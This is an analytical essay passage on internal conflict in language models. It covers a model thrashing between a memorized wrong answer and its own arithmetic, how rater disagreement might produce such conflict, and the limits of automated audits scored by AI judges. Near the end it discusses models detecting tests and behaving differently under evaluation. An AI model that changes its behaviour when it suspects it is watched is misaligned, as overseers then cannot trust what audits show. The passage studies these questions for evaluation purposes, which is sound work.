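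### Why thrashing counts as conflict but not as rater disagreement

The triangle problem fits the definition of internal conflict better than any of the experiments on values. The two answers for the area, 24 and 48, are incompatible. The model's arithmetic would have led to 24 if it had never been trained on the wrong label, and the memorized answer would have led to 48 if the model hadn't calculated. Both affected the same reply, and 24 kept reappearing even though 48 prevailed. A planner that had weighed the two answers and chosen 48 would have had no reason to write that the answer was 24.

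It is also a counterexample to the argument that a model trained on one reward can't have internal conflict. The reward for this problem ranked 48 above 24, so a policy that maximized it would simply write 48. But training had also rewarded correct answers to many other problems, which strengthened a general ability to calculate. The prompt triggered both that ability and the narrow habit of answering 48, which the same reward function had strengthened. The imagined model that learned bluntness from code reviews and tenderness from condolences had a similar conflict.

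The conflict, however, was between one wrong label and the model's own reasoning. No raters disagreed, and nobody involved thought that the area was really 48. Thrashing is good evidence for the last three premises of the argument from disagreement to conflict, that the dispositions are distinct, active together and visibly opposed, but it is no evidence for the first, that the raters' preferences conflict.

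Thrashing seems to need a consistent reward for one answer on a particular prompt and a strong general tendency toward the other. Labels split evenly between 24 and 48 would not have had the same effect, because they would have rewarded both answers equally.

Divided raters could produce that arrangement if the model memorizes individual labels. Suppose 80% of raters prefer frank replies to poets, and each comparison is labeled once. A model trained on these labels should learn to be frank in general, but on about a fifth of the training prompts, the only label favors the encouraging reply. For a model that has learned to be frank, each of these labels is like the wrong answer to the triangle problem. If it memorized some of them, it might conclude in its reasoning that a poet should wait to send off her poem, then tell her in its reply to send it today.

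This is less likely than the triangle case for several reasons. A reward model pools evidence from similar prompts, so a single dissenting label has little influence unless the reward model memorizes it. The language model itself could more plausibly memorize an example under direct preference optimization, especially if developers train on the same data several times. Even then, it would memorize the wording of a long reply rather than one number, and this might not interrupt its reasoning as abruptly.

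To show convincingly that rater disagreement had become internal conflict, researchers would need to know which group each rater belonged to and show that the groups disagreed over priorities rather than facts. They would also need to find a reply in which the model reasons toward one group's verdict but writes the other's. Inside the model, they would need to find a separate feature for each verdict, with both active on the same prompt. Suppressing either feature should then let the other determine the reply without signs of conflict.

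The features would also have to come from the raters' labels. If the memorization account is right, reversals should cluster on training prompts whose label went against the general trend, and rewording those prompts should make reversals rare. A second copy of the model trained on unanimous labels should show fewer reversals.

A careless rater who clicks the wrong button produces the same kind of label as a principled dissenter, so researchers would also need to test the effect of random errors. They could train a third copy on labels from a unanimous group, contradicted by as many random errors as there were dissenting labels. If that copy reversed itself as often as the one trained on real dissent, the conflict would have come from stray labels rather than from the raters' values. The two copies are most likely to differ where the dissenters' choices follow a pattern that the model can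 learn.

These comparisons require many replies when the events are rare. If one copy of a model thrashed in 0.01% of its replies and another half as often, researchers would need about 470,000 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could reduce that number by testing only prompts they expect to cause thrashing.

Conflicts over values may also be harder to see. The model could tell that 48 was wrong by redoing the arithmetic, but it has no comparable check that would make it reject "send it" after reasoning toward "wait". It could add a sentence about the courage of beginners, and the reply would look like an ordinary change of mind. The absence of visible thrashing over values is therefore weak evidence that the model has no conflict over them.

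### Scores for "internal conflict" in audits

The system cards also include a direct measure called "internal conflict". It comes from an automated audit in which one AI model plays the part of users and sets up scenarios for the model under test, and an AI judge scores the transcripts on a list of traits. Anthropic defines internal conflict as evidence of "tension between mutually-incompatible beliefs, drives, or values". This is close to the philosophical definition, except that it requires evidence of tension in a transcript rather than two active dispositions.

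Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on internal conflict than Claude Opus 4.5. A version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations of each model, and the published score is the average. Mythos Preview scored lower on internal conflict than both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For that comparison, Anthropic used about 2,300 investigations per model. Mythos Preview itself and a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training conducted these investigations, and each scored its own.

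The comparison between models is the most useful part because every model in a card faced the same scenarios and judges. A fall in the score therefore probably reflects a real change in what the models write, but it may not reflect a change in what happens inside them. During the audits, Opus 4.6 said it had a "deep, trained pull toward accommodation". A judge could reasonably count this as evidence of conflict, but a model can learn such phrases without being in conflict. Conversely, training a model to sound composed would lower its score even if the conflicting tendencies remained. Anthropic raises a similar worry about spiritual behavior, another trait on the list. It welcomes the decline in that behavior but is concerned that training may have suppressed expressions that matter for welfare.

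A judge from the same model family may also share the blind spots of the model it scores, most obviously when Mythos Preview scores itself. AI judges often disagree about which of two answers is better, and conflict is less clearly defined than answer quality. Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

An average over thousands of transcripts is a poor way to find rare events. If one transcript in 2,400 scored 10 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.004. Thrashing would occur about once in that many transcripts at the rate implied for Opus 4.6's training, and Anthropic doesn't expect it to be common outside training. The audit could therefore show steady improvement without measuring the clearest known form of conflict.

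Models may also behave differently because they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, discusses a newer audit that uses tools for reading a model's internal activity. The audit gives a transcript a high mark for evaluation awareness only when the readings connect the model's belief that it is in a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high mark on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. A model that detects a test might express less tension than usual, or more if it judges that the scenario calls for it.

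That newer method would be a better basis for measuring conflict. An investigator could look for two opposed states in the readings and give a high score only if both were active during the same reply and each affected what the model wrote. By this standard, the triangle problem would score highly even without the remark about a demon, while a fluent essay on being torn between candor and kindness might score zero.
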